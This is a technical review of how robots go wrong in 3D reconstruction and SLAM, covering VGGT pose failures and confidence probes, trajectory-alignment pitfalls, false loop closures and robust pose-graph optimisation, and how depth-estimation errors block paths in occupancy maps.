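The scores are biased towards VGGT-Ω because Li and colleagues made the reference surfaces by running VGGT-Ω on 70 images. The displaced copies are visible without any reference, however, so the difference between the models is real, though its size is uncertain. Li and colleagues suggest that VGGT-Ω benefits from more training data and from training that penalises disagreement between its depth and camera estimates, but they did not test these explanations separately. Results from two buildings seen from the air are also weak evidence of where the limit lies inside a flat.

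A robot that tracks its movement with another sensor could give the model the camera poses, but this can make the reconstruction worse. In Chen and colleagues' tests, true camera poses raised the F-score of the model MapAnything from 0.26 to 0.75 on one dataset but lowered the average F-score of another model, DA3-NGL, from 0.67 to 0.22.

### Camera poses without an error estimate

VGGT's confidence values come from its training. In simplified form, the training penalty for the depth at one pixel is:

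penalty = c × error − α × log c

Here c is the confidence and α is a constant. High confidence lowers the penalty when the error is small and raises it when the error is large, so the network learns to give hard pixels low confidence. The penalty for camera poses has no confidence term, and VGGT outputs no confidence for them.

*Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (Srinivasan and Nordström, 2026) measured how often those poses are wrong. Its main test set, HardMatch, consists of deliberately difficult image pairs, such as a photo and a drawing of the same place. People marked about 11 matching points in each pair. If VGGT's two camera poses are right, the match for a point in one image must lie on a particular line in the other. Srinivasan and Nordström counted a failure when the median distance between the marked points and their lines was over 50 pixels, about 5% of the image's width.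 VGGT failed on 34.9% of the 903 pairs.

It failed far less often on ordinary images. The rotation was wrong by more than 15 degrees in 1.7% of 1,262 pairs of landmark photos. The rotation or the direction of movement was wrong by more than 15 degrees in 7.7% of 1,500 indoor pairs. The three tests define failure differently, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

The indoor pairs are closest to what the mug robot would photograph. In 113 of the 115 failures on these pairs, VGGT estimated the rotation well but the direction of movement badly. This happened mostly when the camera had barely moved. The direction was wrong by more than 15 degrees in 47% of pairs taken less than 10 centimetres apart, and in fewer than 1% of pairs taken more than 40 centimetres apart. Any method that uses two views has this difficulty, because a tiny movement hardly changes the picture. A 5-centimetre step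 estimated 15 degrees off ends only about 1.3 centimetres from the right place, but a robot that chains hundreds of these estimates together can end up far off.

VGGT does output confidence scores for depth and points, but they only weakly predict these failures. For one HardMatch pair, which shows a gate from the air and from the ground, VGGT's confidence was higher than for 74% of the other pairs, yet the marked points missed their lines by 141 pixels. VGGT still failed on 12.2% of the pairs in the top half by confidence.

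Srinivasan and Nordström therefore trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes in the network's internal numbers and leaves the network unchanged. The probe averages the tokens of both images after the last layer that combines them, reduces the average to 128 numbers, and uses a weighted sum of these to estimate the probability that the pose is wrong. The researchers trained it on image pairs with known outcomes and tested it on image categories excluded from training.

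The probe detected failed pairs better than VGGT's own confidence in its 3D points, with a ROC-AUC of 93.5% against 79.7%. ROC-AUC is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen failed pair as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen correct pair. Random guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. A classifier trained on everything VGGT outputs reached only 77.7%, so the network contains information about its failures that does not reach its output.

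The network forms that information when it compares the images. A probe on the layers that process each image separately never exceeded about 65%. Partway through the layers that combine the images, the probe's score rose from 69% to 93% within four layers. The same experiment on π³ gave 91.7% for the probe and 62.2% for the model's own confidence.

ROC-AUC measures ranking, so it does not give the share of alarms that are correct. At its standard threshold, the probe caught 87.6% of the HardMatch failures, and 78.9% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply a false alarm on about 13% of the correct pairs. If the same rates held on images where only 1.7% of poses fail, roughly nine alarms in ten would be false. An engineer could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the probe would then miss more failures.

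The probe also doesn't work on every kind of failure without retraining. It scored 97.5% at ranking the rotation failures in the landmark photos, though there were only 22 of them, and 44.2% on the indoor failures, slightly worse than guessing. A probe trained on indoor pairs scored 91.0%, so a home robot would need one trained on indoor failures before it could use the warnings to stop or take another photo.

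Extra images removed most of the large rotation errors. When VGGT received 16 images at a time instead of two, the share of the same 2,304 pairs of landmark photos with a rotation error above 5 degrees fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. The falling scores that Pan and colleagues reported for π³ don't contradict this, because they tested a different model on much larger collections and also counted small errors and errors in the direction of movement.

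A later step can compensate for the remaining failures if they are rare. Srinivasan and Nordström combined VGGT's pairwise rotation estimates for sets of 16 photos, in which fewer than 2% of the pairs had failed. Ordinary least squares gave an average error of 1.27 degrees, and a robust method, which gives less weight to estimates that disagree with the rest, reduced this to 0.70 degrees. Removing the pairs that the probe scored as least reliable reduced it only slightly further, to 0.66 degrees.

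### How alignment hides a failure

Before calculating absolute trajectory error, researchers fit the estimated route to the true one. This fit removes a constant offset, but it can also hide much of a sudden tracking failure.

Suppose the mug robot drives 9 metres down a straight corridor and records its position at ten points, 1 metre apart. The first five estimates are exact. Then the tracking jumps 1 metre to the left, and the last five estimates are all 1 metre off. The true root-mean-square error is:

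√((5 × 0² + 5 × 1²) / 10) ≈ 0.71 metres

The usual fit minimises the average squared distance over all ten points. Shifting the whole route half a metre to the right makes every point wrong by half a metre, and the score falls to 0.50. Also turning the route by about 9 degrees and shrinking it slightly lowers the score to 0.24. The largest error then appears to be about 42 centimetres, and the five exact estimates look wrong. The reported error is about a third of the true one, but the robot's own position estimate is still a metre too far to the left.

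Chen and colleagues measured this effect by damaging real, accurately measured routes in known ways, so that they knew the correct alignment. When they replaced 45% of the positions with random ones, the standard fit typically understated the error by a factor of 2.6. When they made the last 45% of the route jump, it understated the error by a factor of about two. With a jump in only the last 5%, the reported error was typically 10% too low. The fit can therefore understate the error most on the routes with the worst failures, which makes a broken method look closer to a good one.

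Their replacement fit also uses the camera's orientation at each point and gives little weight to points that disagree strongly with the rest. It gave the correct error for both jumps and random positions. With gradual drift, where no part of the route is exactly right, every fit they tried, including this one, underestimated the error by about half or more.

Alignment can also make a good model look worse. Chen and colleagues scored the same VGGT-Ω depth maps after two fits in depth. The relative error was 6.6% with a robust fit and 10.4% with ordinary least squares, because a few badly wrong pixels pulled the least-squares fit away from the rest. A published difference of a few percentage points between two models may therefore come from the scoring.

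### Reconstruction on real robot routes

*Learning to Localize Reference Trajectories in Image-Space for Visual Navigation* (Busch, Vahs and colleagues, 2026) tried VGGT and MASt3R, which works on image pairs, on the routes it used to test a drone and a four-legged robot. Both models often produced inconsistent camera poses or failed reconstructions. VGGT took about 0.2 seconds per route and MASt3R about 5 minutes. MASt3R's pose estimates were also noisy and inconsistent when it matched a robot's current view against the recorded route.

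The researchers, who were presenting a competing method, showed pictures of the reconstructions but gave no error measurements. They did not test VGGT-Ω. Still, the routes were real ones that a robot had to follow, and the researchers judged the reconstructions unusable for navigation without substantial extra processing.

Their own method predicts where the recorded route would appear in the robot's current image, so the robot can steer towards it without building a 3D model of the route. With a local planner, it completed 94% to 98% of runs in simulated and real environments. But the planner avoids obstacles using depth predicted by a separate network, so a wrong distance can still lead the robot into a wall.

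## How a robot loses its position: drift and false place matches

How far a robot drifts depends heavily on the sensor it uses to track its movement. *P-PoseMem* (Sier, Salmasi and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of odometry on a 99-metre indoor loop. The laser-based estimate ended about 10 centimetres from the start, and the stereo-camera estimate ended about 20 metres away. A loop closure can remove most of this error, but a false one, in which the robot mistakes another place for its starting point, adds a new error that may be larger.

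### Fitting a route to its measurements

Most SLAM systems correct the route by pose-graph optimisation. The graph has a node for each recorded pose, for example one every 2 metres, and a constraint for each measurement that links two poses. Odometry links each pose to the next, and a loop closure links poses from two visits to what appears to be the same place. Olivastri, Pretto and Fischer (2026), in *TACO*, give the standard formula:

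estimated route = the poses that minimise Σ eᵢⱼᵀ Ωᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ

The sum runs over all constraints. The error eᵢⱼ is the difference between the measured movement from pose i to pose j and the movement that the estimated poses imply. Ωᵢⱼ is the inverse of the measurement's covariance, so more precise measurements get more weight. If the poses are positions along a line and all measurements have equal weight, this is ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors.

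A correct loop closure spreads the drift in small amounts around the loop. Suppose a robot drives around a block of rooms in 40 steps and returns to its start, but its odometry places it 41 centimetres short. When the robot recognises the start, least squares divides the gap equally among the 40 steps and the closure, so each absorbs 1 centimetre.

The same arithmetic can ruin a map. A robot drives straight down a 40-metre corridor, and its odometry correctly records four steps of 10 metres. The two ends of the corridor look alike, so the place-recognition software reports that the robot is back where it started. If the software trusts all five measurements equally and estimates each step as d metres long, it minimises:

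4 × (d − 10)² + (4d − 0)²

The minimum is at d = 2, so the 40-metre corridor shrinks to 8 metres. Each step is now 8 metres shorter than the odometry measured, and the two ends, which should coincide according to the closure, are 8 metres apart. Since all five constraints are off by the same amount, the result does not show which one to remove. Removing any of them makes the other four agree perfectly. Removing the closure gives a 40-metre corridor, while removing the last step gives a path in which the robot drives 30 metres forwards and then jumps 30 metres back.

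The software needs an explicit assumption that robots don't jump 30 metres. Olivastri and colleagues assume that odometry is noisy but never grossly wrong, and their method gives it ten times its normal weight when checking a new closure. In the corridor, this makes each step 2.9 metres too short and leaves the closure off by 28.6 metres, so the closure stands out. The assumption fails if the wheels spin on a wet floor for several seconds.

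A false closure is harder to notice on a long route. Suppose a route has 100 steps, each with a typical error of 5 centimetres, and the software gives a closure that is wrong by 5 metres the same weight as a step. Each constraint then absorbs about 5 centimetres of the error, which is no more than its usual error, so testing each constraint separately finds nothing wrong. If odometry gets ten times the weight, the closure still disagrees with the adjusted route by 45 centimetres, which is easy to detect. After 1,000 steps, the same weighting leaves a disagreement of only 5 centimetres. Olivastri and colleagues identify long routes without earlier closures as the weak point of their test.

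### Places that look alike

Most false closures come from perceptual aliasing, in which different places produce similar sensor data. In *Modeling Perceptual Aliasing in SLAM via Discrete-Continuous Graphical Models*, Lajoie, Hu and colleagues (2019) call it one of the main causes of SLAM failure. Aliasing depends on the sensor as well as the building. Cadena and colleagues point out that two rooms of the same shape can look identical to a laser scanner that measures a single horizontal slice. A camera can distinguish them by their colours and furniture.

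Robots that recognise places with cameras have this problem too. A common method, called bag of words, describes each image by the small visual patterns it contains. According to the survey *Semantic Visual Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2025), this method is prone to aliasing, or confusing different places that look alike, and to errors when the viewpoint changes. A newer detector, *Bag-of-Word-Groups (BoWG)* (2025), was more accurate than earlier ones in places that look alike, but its settings may need adjusting for very different environments.

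Aliasing does more damage than random mistakes because it produces false matches that agree with one another. If the mug robot works in a building with two identical hallways 15 metres apart, it can drive down the second hallway and match each door and light switch to its counterpart in the first. Every match then implies the same 15-metre shift. Random mistakes would imply many different shifts, so a majority vote would expose them. Lajoie and colleagues attribute this agreement to the robot recording one similar-looking view after another.

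### How the damage spreads

Drift and false matches distort a map in different ways. Drift can duplicate walls, as with the mug robot's second living-room door. If the robot mistakes one hallway for another, it draws both in the same place, so a cabinet in one appears in the other as well. The optimisation also bends the rooms between the two hallways to make the ends fit, even if the robot had mapped those rooms correctly.

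Positions the robot stored earlier can also become wrong, even when a loop closure is right. Sier and colleagues drove a wheeled robot on eight runs through corridors and outdoor areas, and recorded where it first saw each object. The software accepted 761 loop closures, which the researchers checked against a laser-based route. These closures moved the robot's recorded poses by a median of 2 to 11 metres, depending on the route, and by up to 47 metres.

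When the software fixed each object's coordinates at the first sighting, they didn't move with the map. They ended up a median of 2.75 metres from the object, and 86% of 1,667 objects were off by more than a metre. When the software instead stored each object's position relative to the pose from which the robot had seen it, the stored position moved with that pose, and the median error fell to 1.11 metres.

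The researchers then sent the robot to five objects, once with each kind of coordinate. It came within reach of all five with the updated coordinates and three with the fixed ones. For one fire extinguisher, both coordinates were about a metre off, but the robot failed with the fixed one because it was on the far side of a partition. The distance error alone would not have predicted that failure. The trial had only ten drives, and the operator who judged whether the robot had arrived knew which coordinates it was using, so the trial illustrates the problem but gives only a rough measure of it.

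A wrong position can also make the robot miss later matches. To save computing time, many systems look for matches only near the robot's estimated position. Ebadi, Palieri and colleagues (2020) note in *DARE-SLAM* that a robot that has drifted far enough searches the wrong area and misses true loop closures, so the drift continues.

False closures have a similar effect. Olivastri and colleagues' test compares each new closure with those it has already accepted. If it has accepted a false one, a later true closure may contradict the distorted map and be rejected. They therefore added a second check of the last ten closures. It gives each closure a switch value between 0 and 1, which the optimisation lowers if the closure fits badly, and removes closures with values below 0.9.

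These errors also spread between robots that share a map. Agha, Otsu and colleagues (2025) warn in *An Addendum to NeBula* that a single false closure can corrupt the localisation of every robot in a team. The optimisation adjusts all the routes together, so a robot that has never been near the confusing hallway can still get a wrong position.

### Checking whether matches agree

One defence compares the closures with each other before adding them to the graph. Mangelson, Dominic and colleagues designed it for robots that have separate maps and don't know their positions relative to each other (*Pairwise Consistent Measurement Set Maximization for Robust Multi-robot Map Merging*, 2018).

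The software checks every pair of closures between the two maps. For each pair, it traces a loop from the first map to the second through one closure, along the second robot's route, back through the other closure, and along the first robot's route to the starting point. If both closures are right, the loop ends where it started, apart from ordinary measurement error. The software then looks for the largest group of closures in which every pair agrees, which is known as the maximum clique problem.

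When two maps differ only by a shift along one line, three true closures might put the second map 11.9, 12.0 and 12.1 metres from the first, while two false ones might put it 5 and 20 metres away. If the software tolerates differences of up to 30 centimetres, the three true closures form the largest group, so it keeps them and discards the other two. But if a repeated hallway produces four false closures that all put the second map about 5 metres away, they form the largest group, and the software discards the true ones.

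*Who Went Where When on the Lunar Surface* (Holden, Dayoub and colleagues, 2026) states that this method and similar ones assume the true measurements agree with each other and outnumber any group of false ones that agree. This assumption can fail by accident in a repetitive building, and a robot can break it deliberately by reporting false data.

### Reducing the weight of bad matches

Graduated non-convexity keeps all the closures in the graph at first and gradually reduces the weight of those that fit badly. Because ordinary least squares squares each error, a closure that is off by 40 metres counts 1,600 times as much as one that is off by 1 metre. A robust cost levels off for large errors, which limits the influence of any single closure. But such a cost can have many local minima, solutions that are best only among similar ones, so an optimiser that starts near a wrong route may stay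 there.

Yang, Antonante and colleagues (2019), in *Graduated Non-Convexity for Robust Spatial Perception*, start with a cost close to ordinary least squares and change it step by step into the robust one. In one version, the software repeats three steps:

1. Find the best route with the current weights, which all start at 1.
2. Measure each closure's remaining error r and give the closure a new weight, w = (μc² / (r² + μc²))².
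3. Lower μ and start again.

Here c sets how large a normal error can be. A high μ keeps most weights close to 1, and a lower μ gives large errors less weight.

In the corridor example, c is 1 metre, and μ starts at 128 and halves each time. The odometry keeps its full weight throughout. The first solution makes the corridor 8 metres long and leaves the closure off by 8 metres, so the closure's weight falls to 0.44. The second solution is 14.4 metres long, and the weight falls to 0.06. The third is 32.7 metres long and the weight falls below 0.001, so the false closure has almost no influence on the fourth, which is 39.9 metres long.

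This works only because the odometry kept its full weight. If the software reweighted all five constraints, each would have an error of 8 metres, so all would get the same weight. The corridor would then stay 8 metres long however many times the software repeated the steps.

Yang and colleagues found that their method tolerated 70% to 80% false measurements in several kinds of task, but they can't guarantee that it finds the best solution. The result also depends on how quickly μ changes. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2023) report in *Efficient Graduated Non-Convexity for Pose Graph Optimization* that changing μ too fast can trap the optimiser in a local minimum, while changing it too slowly wastes computing time. They tested an existing version, riSAM, on a standard dataset after adding 50% false closures. Only about 8 in 10,000 of the closures that riSAM accepted were false, but the estimated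 route still collapsed. With their own schedule for changing μ, the software accepted no false closures on that dataset.

Olivastri and colleagues compared several methods on seven datasets, counting a run as successful if the absolute trajectory error was below 0.75 metres. They counted successes because the average error can mislead. An estimated route that has collapsed almost to a point can have a lower average error than one that is mostly right but has a section out of place.

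On the three 3D datasets, graduated non-convexity succeeded in every run when 10% of the loop closures were false, but in only 43% of runs when half were. Dynamic covariance scaling and switchable constraints, two older methods that also give less weight to badly fitting closures, succeeded in 100% and 97% of runs when half the closures were false. TACO, the researchers' own method, succeeded in 83%.

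On the 2D datasets with half the closures false, graduated non-convexity scored 92.5%, slightly better than TACO's 90%. But it took an average of 23 seconds to process each new closure, while TACO took 45 milliseconds. A robot driving at half a metre per second would travel more than 11 metres before graduated non-convexity finished processing one closure.

These success rates are probably too optimistic for a building with repeated hallways. The researchers made the false closures by linking randomly chosen poses, so the closures rarely agreed with one another.

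Lajoie and colleagues modelled that agreement by linking neighbouring closures, so that rejecting one makes it easier to reject the next. Their method recovered correct routes even when half the closures were false and closely related, but their implementation was slow. *Change-Robust Online Topological Memory for Long-Term Relocalization and Semantic Navigation* (2026) describes another approach, in which the robot keeps several possible routes, each with a weight, and merges two of them only after accepting a closure between them. The robot can therefore put off a doubtful decision, but accepting a false closure would still merge the wrong routes.

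### Results from underground robots

Mines have long routes and tunnels that look alike. Team CoSTAR, a group from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and several universities, built its mapping system for the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in which teams of robots explored tunnels, caves and underground urban sites.

Ebadi and colleagues, who worked on this system, tried to prevent false closures before the optimisation. In a smooth, straight tunnel, a laser scan hardly changes as the robot moves forward, so the software can't determine how far along the tunnel the robot is. Their method detects such stretches and excludes them from matching. In more distinctive places, such as junctions, it compares the scan with the robot's whole earlier route, so drift doesn't restrict the search.

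In *LAMP 2.0*, Chang, Ebadi and colleagues (2022) then compared the team's improved system with its predecessor, LAMP, on recordings from four sites. The new system widens its search for matches as the robot travels farther, tries the most promising matches first, and roughly aligns the two laser scans in each match before refining the alignment. It also replaces the old consistency check with graduated non-convexity. The table gives the absolute trajectory errors of four wheeled robots in a limestone mine in Kentucky.

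| Distance driven | LAMP | LAMP 2.0 without matches between robots | LAMP 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,204 m | 5.34 m | 0.90 m | 1.01 m |
| 1,526 m | 2.85 m | 0.75 m | 0.71 m |
| 1,678 m | 2.11 m | 1.33 m | 1.31 m |
| 896 m | 5.49 m | 0.86 m | 0.69 m |

Across all four sites, the error fell for 12 of 13 robots. It rose from 0.99 to 1.31 metres for the other, a legged robot in an abandoned power plant. Most of the improvement in the Kentucky mine came from better matches within each robot's own route. Adding matches between robots slightly reduced the error for three of the four robots in the mine and slightly increased it for the fourth.

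The old system's errors of up to 5 metres in the Kentucky mine were probably drift that it had too few closures to correct. Of 22,616 possible matches, only 14 passed its scan alignment, and it used 11. The new system found 885 and used 197.

Chang and colleagues changed several parts at once, so the table doesn't show how much graduated non-convexity contributed, but they also tested the rejection methods separately. Both the old consistency check and graduated non-convexity gave much smaller errors than using no closures or accepting every closure. Agha and colleagues describe the errors without rejection as unacceptably large in almost all cases. The consistency check let some false closures through in a coal mine and rejected too many true ones in the Kentucky mine. Graduated non-convexity was generally more accurate, and it worked in the power plant even though it rejected 81% of the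 closures it received there.

Stricter matching rejected more true matches as well as more false ones. On the competition's final course, one of the new methods for rough alignment reduced the share of false matches that passed from 7.4% to 0.6% and the share of true matches that passed from 83% to 68%.

### Slow drift and sudden false matches

Drift is hard to detect because each new movement estimate fits the one before, and the robot has nothing to check its route against until it returns to a place it knows. Engineers can still predict the drift's rough size. Cadena and colleagues put it at less than 0.5% of the distance travelled for good systems that combine a camera with motion sensors. A camera can do much worse, as the 20-metre error on Sier and colleagues' 99-metre loop shows. Heading errors can also make sideways drift grow faster than the distance travelled.

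A false match is easier to detect when the robot hasn't drifted far. The match makes the estimated position jump, and the software can compare the size of the jump with the expected drift. If drift is 0.5% of the distance travelled, a robot that has driven 20 metres should be off by no more than 10 centimetres. A match that moves its estimated position 3 metres, to the next door along the hallway, is then almost certainly false. After 2 kilometres, the drift could be 10 metres, and the same 3-metre jump would look like an ordinary correction.

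A false match that gets through usually does more harm than drift. Drift builds up gradually, so nearby objects stay in roughly the right positions relative to the robot, while a false match can immediately map two distant rooms to the same place. Olivastri and colleagues consider accepting a false closure more dangerous than missing a true one, which mainly leaves the drift uncorrected. Their 2D tests support this. Adding the second check reduced the share of true closures the system kept from about 95% to 90%, but raised the success rate by about 15 percentage points.

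A robot can't just reject every doubtful match, though, as the old CoSTAR system's errors in Kentucky show. It works better to look for loop closures often and in distinctive places, while the robot's drift is still small enough for a false match to stand out.

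## From a wrong map to a wrong path

A robot that knows exactly where it is can still build a wrong map if its depth readings are wrong. *ERA* gave two object-search systems, VLFM and L3MVN, perfect poses but replaced their depth sensor with depth predicted from camera images, which was off by about 10% on average. VLFM's success rate fell from 68.2% to 10.8%, and L3MVN's fell from 63.2% to 29.2%. The drops come from how mapping software turns depth readings into occupied and free cells, and how a planner uses those cells.

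### From depth readings to a path

Each depth reading is evidence about a whole line of cells. The cell where the reading ends probably contains a surface, and the cells between the camera and that point are probably free. Mapping software traces this line through the grid, a step called ray casting.

Hornung, Wurm and colleagues (2013), in *OctoMap*, describe a standard way to combine many readings. For each cell, the software stores the log-odds L of the probability P that the cell is occupied:

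L = log(P / (1 − P))

An unknown cell starts with a log-odds value, L, of 0, which means a 50% probability that it is occupied. In the laser scanner experiments, each reading that ended in the cell added 0.85 to L, and each reading that passed through it subtracted 0.4. After three readings end in a cell, L is 2.55 and the probability is about 93%. Seven readings must then pass through the cell before L drops below zero.

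OctoMap also keeps L between −2 and 3.5. If the robot has measured a closed door 100 times and someone then opens it, the map needs nine contrary readings to show the change. Without the upper limit, L would have reached 85, and the map would need 213 contrary readings.

A wrong distance estimate can cause either kind of map error. Suppose a wall is 3 metres away and the depth network estimates 3.3 metres. The line then passes through the wall, so the software lowers L in the wall's cells and puts an obstacle 30 centimetres behind them. If this happens often enough, the wall's cells become false free space. An estimate of 2.7 metres puts a false obstacle in front of the wall.

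Next, the software widens the obstacles, so that the planner can treat the robot as a single point. This step is called inflation. Any cell closer to an obstacle than the robot's inscribed radius, the distance from its centre to the nearest edge of its body, is off limits, because a robot centred there would certainly collide. Farther out, the cost falls with distance. ROS's *Inflation Costmap Plugin*, the documentation for an older version of the software, gives the formula:

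cost = 253 × e^(−k × (d − r))

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, r is the inscribed radius and k sets how quickly the cost falls with distance. By default, k is 10 and no cost is added more than 55 centimetres from the obstacle. Nav2's *Inflation Layer Parameters* lists the same defaults for the current software. For a round mug robot with a radius of 25 centimetres, a cell 35 centimetres from a wall has a cost of 93, and a cell 45 centimetres away has a cost of 34.

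Inflation also widens false obstacles. A single false obstacle cell 5 centimetres across in the middle of a 90-centimetre doorway leaves about 42 centimetres on each side. The robot is 50 centimetres wide, so it cannot plan a path through the doorway.

Many planners then search outwards from the goal, cell by cell, and record the lowest total cost of travelling from each cell to the goal. When the search reaches the robot, the path follows the falling costs to the goal. If the search runs out of cells first, the planner finds no path.

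### Collisions and stranded robots

The same robot can collide because of false free space and get stuck because of false obstacles. In *MonoMPC*, Sharma, Jadhav and colleagues (2025) drove a small wheeled robot through indoor courses cluttered with cardboard boxes. A network estimated depth from the robot's single colour camera, and the standard ROS planners used a costmap built from those estimates.

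With a speed limit of 0.5 metres per second, the robot collided in 25% of 60 runs and got stuck in 51.6%. With a limit of 1 metre per second, it collided in 48.3% and got stuck in 48.3%, so only about 2 runs in 60 avoided both. The offset between the estimated and real surfaces changed with the position of the boxes and the camera's view, so no fixed correction would have worked. Sometimes the goal lay inside a widened false obstacle, and the planner could find no path to it.

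Sharma and colleagues then kept the estimated depth but stopped using it as a map. They trained a network that takes the estimated points and a planned series of velocity commands and predicts the robot's smallest clearance along the way, and the spread of that prediction. They used laser measurements as the correct answers during training, so the network could learn how wrong the depth estimates tend to be. A planner then chose commands with a low risk of collision. The robot collided in 6.6% of runs and never got stuck.

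The predicted spread mattered a great deal. When the researchers trained a version that was nearly certain of every prediction, collisions rose to 41.5%.

### How a 10% depth error ended the search

VLFM and L3MVN look for a named kind of object, such as a chair, in a building they have not mapped. In *VLFM* (2023), the robot first turns in a full circle to start its map, then drives to frontiers, preferring those that a vision-language model rates as likely to lead to the target. L3MVN ranks frontiers with a language model. VLFM stops when it has no frontiers left, which makes sense if the map is right, because a fully explored building has none.

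*ERA* tested both systems in 1,000 simulated episodes, in which the agent had to stop within a metre of the target. The predicted depth came from Depth Anything 3, a feed-forward reconstruction model that also received the true camera poses. Its depth error was below 6.7% in half of the images.

To find out why such a small error did so much damage, the researchers followed VLFM's route in 120 episodes and built its map twice from the same poses, once with sensor depth and once with predicted depth. The predicted-depth map lost all its frontiers in 114 episodes, and in half of those episodes this happened during the first turn on the spot. In 108 episodes, obstacles on this map completely enclosed the agent, typically in an area of 6.5 square metres. Neither happened with sensor depth.

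About 68% of the false obstacles were within 25 centimetres of a real obstacle, and fewer than 1% were more than a metre away. Most came from the edges of objects, where the network blurs a near surface into the one behind it, or from surfaces that were slightly out of place.

A 10% error at 3 metres is 30 centimetres. As the mug robot turns in the hall, its estimate of the kitchen door frame's position may shift by that much from one image to the next. VLFM never removes an obstacle cell, so the frame on its map grows to cover every estimate. When both sides of the frame have thickened enough, the doorway closes on the map. The free cells in the hall then no longer touch unknown space, so there is no frontier and the search ends.

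The robot could discover the mistake by looking at the doorway from another position, but the wrong map does not prompt it to move. VLFM got a clear view of its target in 88% of episodes with sensor depth and in 27% with predicted depth. L3MVN failed slightly differently because it gives up when its planner finds no path to an exploration goal for 27 steps in a row.

### Letting later views correct the map

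ERA, the system that the researchers built in response, makes obstacles easy to remove. Each cell has an evidence score e, which starts at 0 and stays between −3 and 3. The cell counts as occupied when e is above 0. After each image, the software updates the score:

- if the image shows an obstacle in the cell, e becomes min(3, max(0, e) + 1.5)
- if the image shows free space there, e becomes max(−3, e − 1.5)
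- otherwise, e stays the same

Suppose three images wrongly show a surface across the kitchen doorway. The first raises the score from 0 to 1.5, the second raises it to 3, and the third leaves it at 3. The robot then moves, and two new images show clear floor there. The score falls to 1.5 and then to 0, so the map shows the doorway as open again. Under OctoMap's laser settings, undoing the same three mistakes would take seven contrary readings.

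New obstacles appear on the map at once. If someone puts a chair in a cell with a score of −3, the first image of the chair raises the score to 1.5, because the rule discards the earlier evidence of free space.

ERA also uses the robot's own movement as evidence. It resets to −3 every cell that the robot's body has passed through. If a forward step fails, the software blocks a small disc at the point the robot was trying to reach, and no image can clear it.

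The researchers compared this rule with six others using the same 120 routes and the same predicted depth. The table shows the share of false and real obstacle cells that remained on each map at the end. It also shows the share of images after which the robot had no reachable frontier, counting only images after which a map built from sensor depth still had one.

| Map rule | False obstacles left | Real obstacles left | No reachable frontier |
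|---|---|---|---|
| VLFM | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| SG-Nav | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| SemExp | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| ApexNav | 87% | 100% | 83% |
| L3MVN | 56% | 97% | 59% |
| Map rebuilt every 30 images | 24% | 45% | 53% |
| ERA | 24% | 89% | 45% |

With its normal settings, ApexNav needs 28 images of free space to clear a cell that a single image marked occupied. When the researchers changed the settings so that two images of free space could clear even a well-supported obstacle, the share of images without a reachable frontier fell to 38%, lower than ERA's. But that version still kept 46% of the false obstacles and lost more of the real ones. Rebuilding the map from recent images removes as many false obstacles as ERA does, and also more than half of the real ones.

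ERA's map never walled the robot in on these routes, while VLFM's did in 47% of the images the researchers checked. Part of that difference comes from the design, since a robot can always drive back over cells that the software has reset to free.

Even with ERA's map, the robot had no reachable frontier almost half of the time, so better map updating alone was not enough. The researchers therefore let the robot choose goals anywhere in the free space it could reach, including places it had already mapped. The software ranks viewpoints higher if they overlook unknown space or lie in poorly covered regions, and it penalises long routes and repeated visits. If no viewpoint overlooks unknown space, the robot still moves, and the new view may clear a false obstacle from the map.

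Adding these changes to VLFM, with the same predicted depth, shows how much each one contributes:

| VLFM with predicted depth | Success |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.8% |
| Looks around once more before giving up, and no longer ignores small unexplored areas | 17.7% |
| Also removes obstacles by ERA's rule | 50.7% |
| Also drives to other viewpoints when no frontier is left | 61.7% |

The final figure is 90% of what VLFM achieved with a depth sensor, although the depth was no more accurate than before. L3MVN recovered similarly, from 29.2% to 59.1%. Discarding the 18% of pixels that looked least reliable is simpler, but it raised VLFM only to 42.2%. This filter misses errors that vary smoothly across an image, and any error it misses stays on the map.

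The complete ERA system succeeded in 70.1% of episodes with predicted depth and 70.7% with sensor depth. When it could not clear obstacles, success fell to 13.9%. When it could drive only to frontiers, success fell to 32.6% with predicted depth but by less than five percentage points with sensor depth. Exploring from frontiers is therefore a reasonable method that fails when the map is unreliable.

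The result also held with VGGT, a less accurate depth model. Its error averaged 16.7% on one set of images, compared with 11.0% for Depth Anything 3. VLFM's success rate with VGGT was 8.3%, and the two main changes raised it to 59.8%.

ERA handles the target's position differently from the map, replacing it with the latest sighting rather than averaging repeated ones. Depth errors in two views from camera positions 18 to 50 centimetres apart had a correlation of 0.87, so averaging such a pair removes only about 3% of the error, compared with 29% if the errors were independent. Moving closer reduces the error much more. The typical error on the target's surface fell from 18 centimetres at a distance of about 4 metres to less than 4 centimetres within a metre.

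All these tests used exact poses. In the separate drift test, ERA kept most of its success rate even at the highest noise level. At a middle level, with final errors of 29 centimetres and 3.4 degrees, its success rate was almost unchanged at 69.9%, and its routes were hardly less efficient. Clearing contradicted obstacles from the map may also help when drift has put obstacles in the wrong place, but the researchers did not run the drift test with the clearing rule switched off.

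The researchers also tested the system on a wheeled humanoid in university corridors, using one camera and uncorrected wheel odometry. In 11 of 12 runs, the robot stopped within a metre of its target. They then compared three versions from the same six starting points. The version with VLFM's map rule and frontier goals failed every time, adding the clearing rule gave one success, and adding the free choice of viewpoints gave six. Six starts is a small sample, but the versions ranked in the same order as in simulation.

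The simulated success rate understates the harm of clearing obstacles from the map so readily. ERA's map wrongly marked 11% of its real obstacle cells as free space. In the benchmark, an agent that bumps into an obstacle loses a step and learns where the obstacle is, but a real robot might break a vase or fall down a stair.

### Glass and glare

Even a good laser scanner can produce false free space where there is glass, because the beam can pass straight through it. *GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) requires a correct map to mark every cell that contains glass as occupied and every cell that contains no physical surface as free. Without the second condition, a method could meet the requirement by marking the whole building as occupied.

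GlassGuard finds glass in the camera image, looks for its frame in the laser points, and places a flat pane between the parts of the frame. If a 4-metre pane is correctly placed at one end but its angle is off by 10 degrees, the other end is about 70 centimetres out of place, which could block half a corridor. GlassGuard therefore separately calculates the pane's direction from the edges in the image, and rejects the pane if the two directions differ too much, with a stricter limit for longer panes. It can also remove a pane if, in later views, the pane no longer lines up with the glass in the image or crosses floor the robot can walk or drive on.

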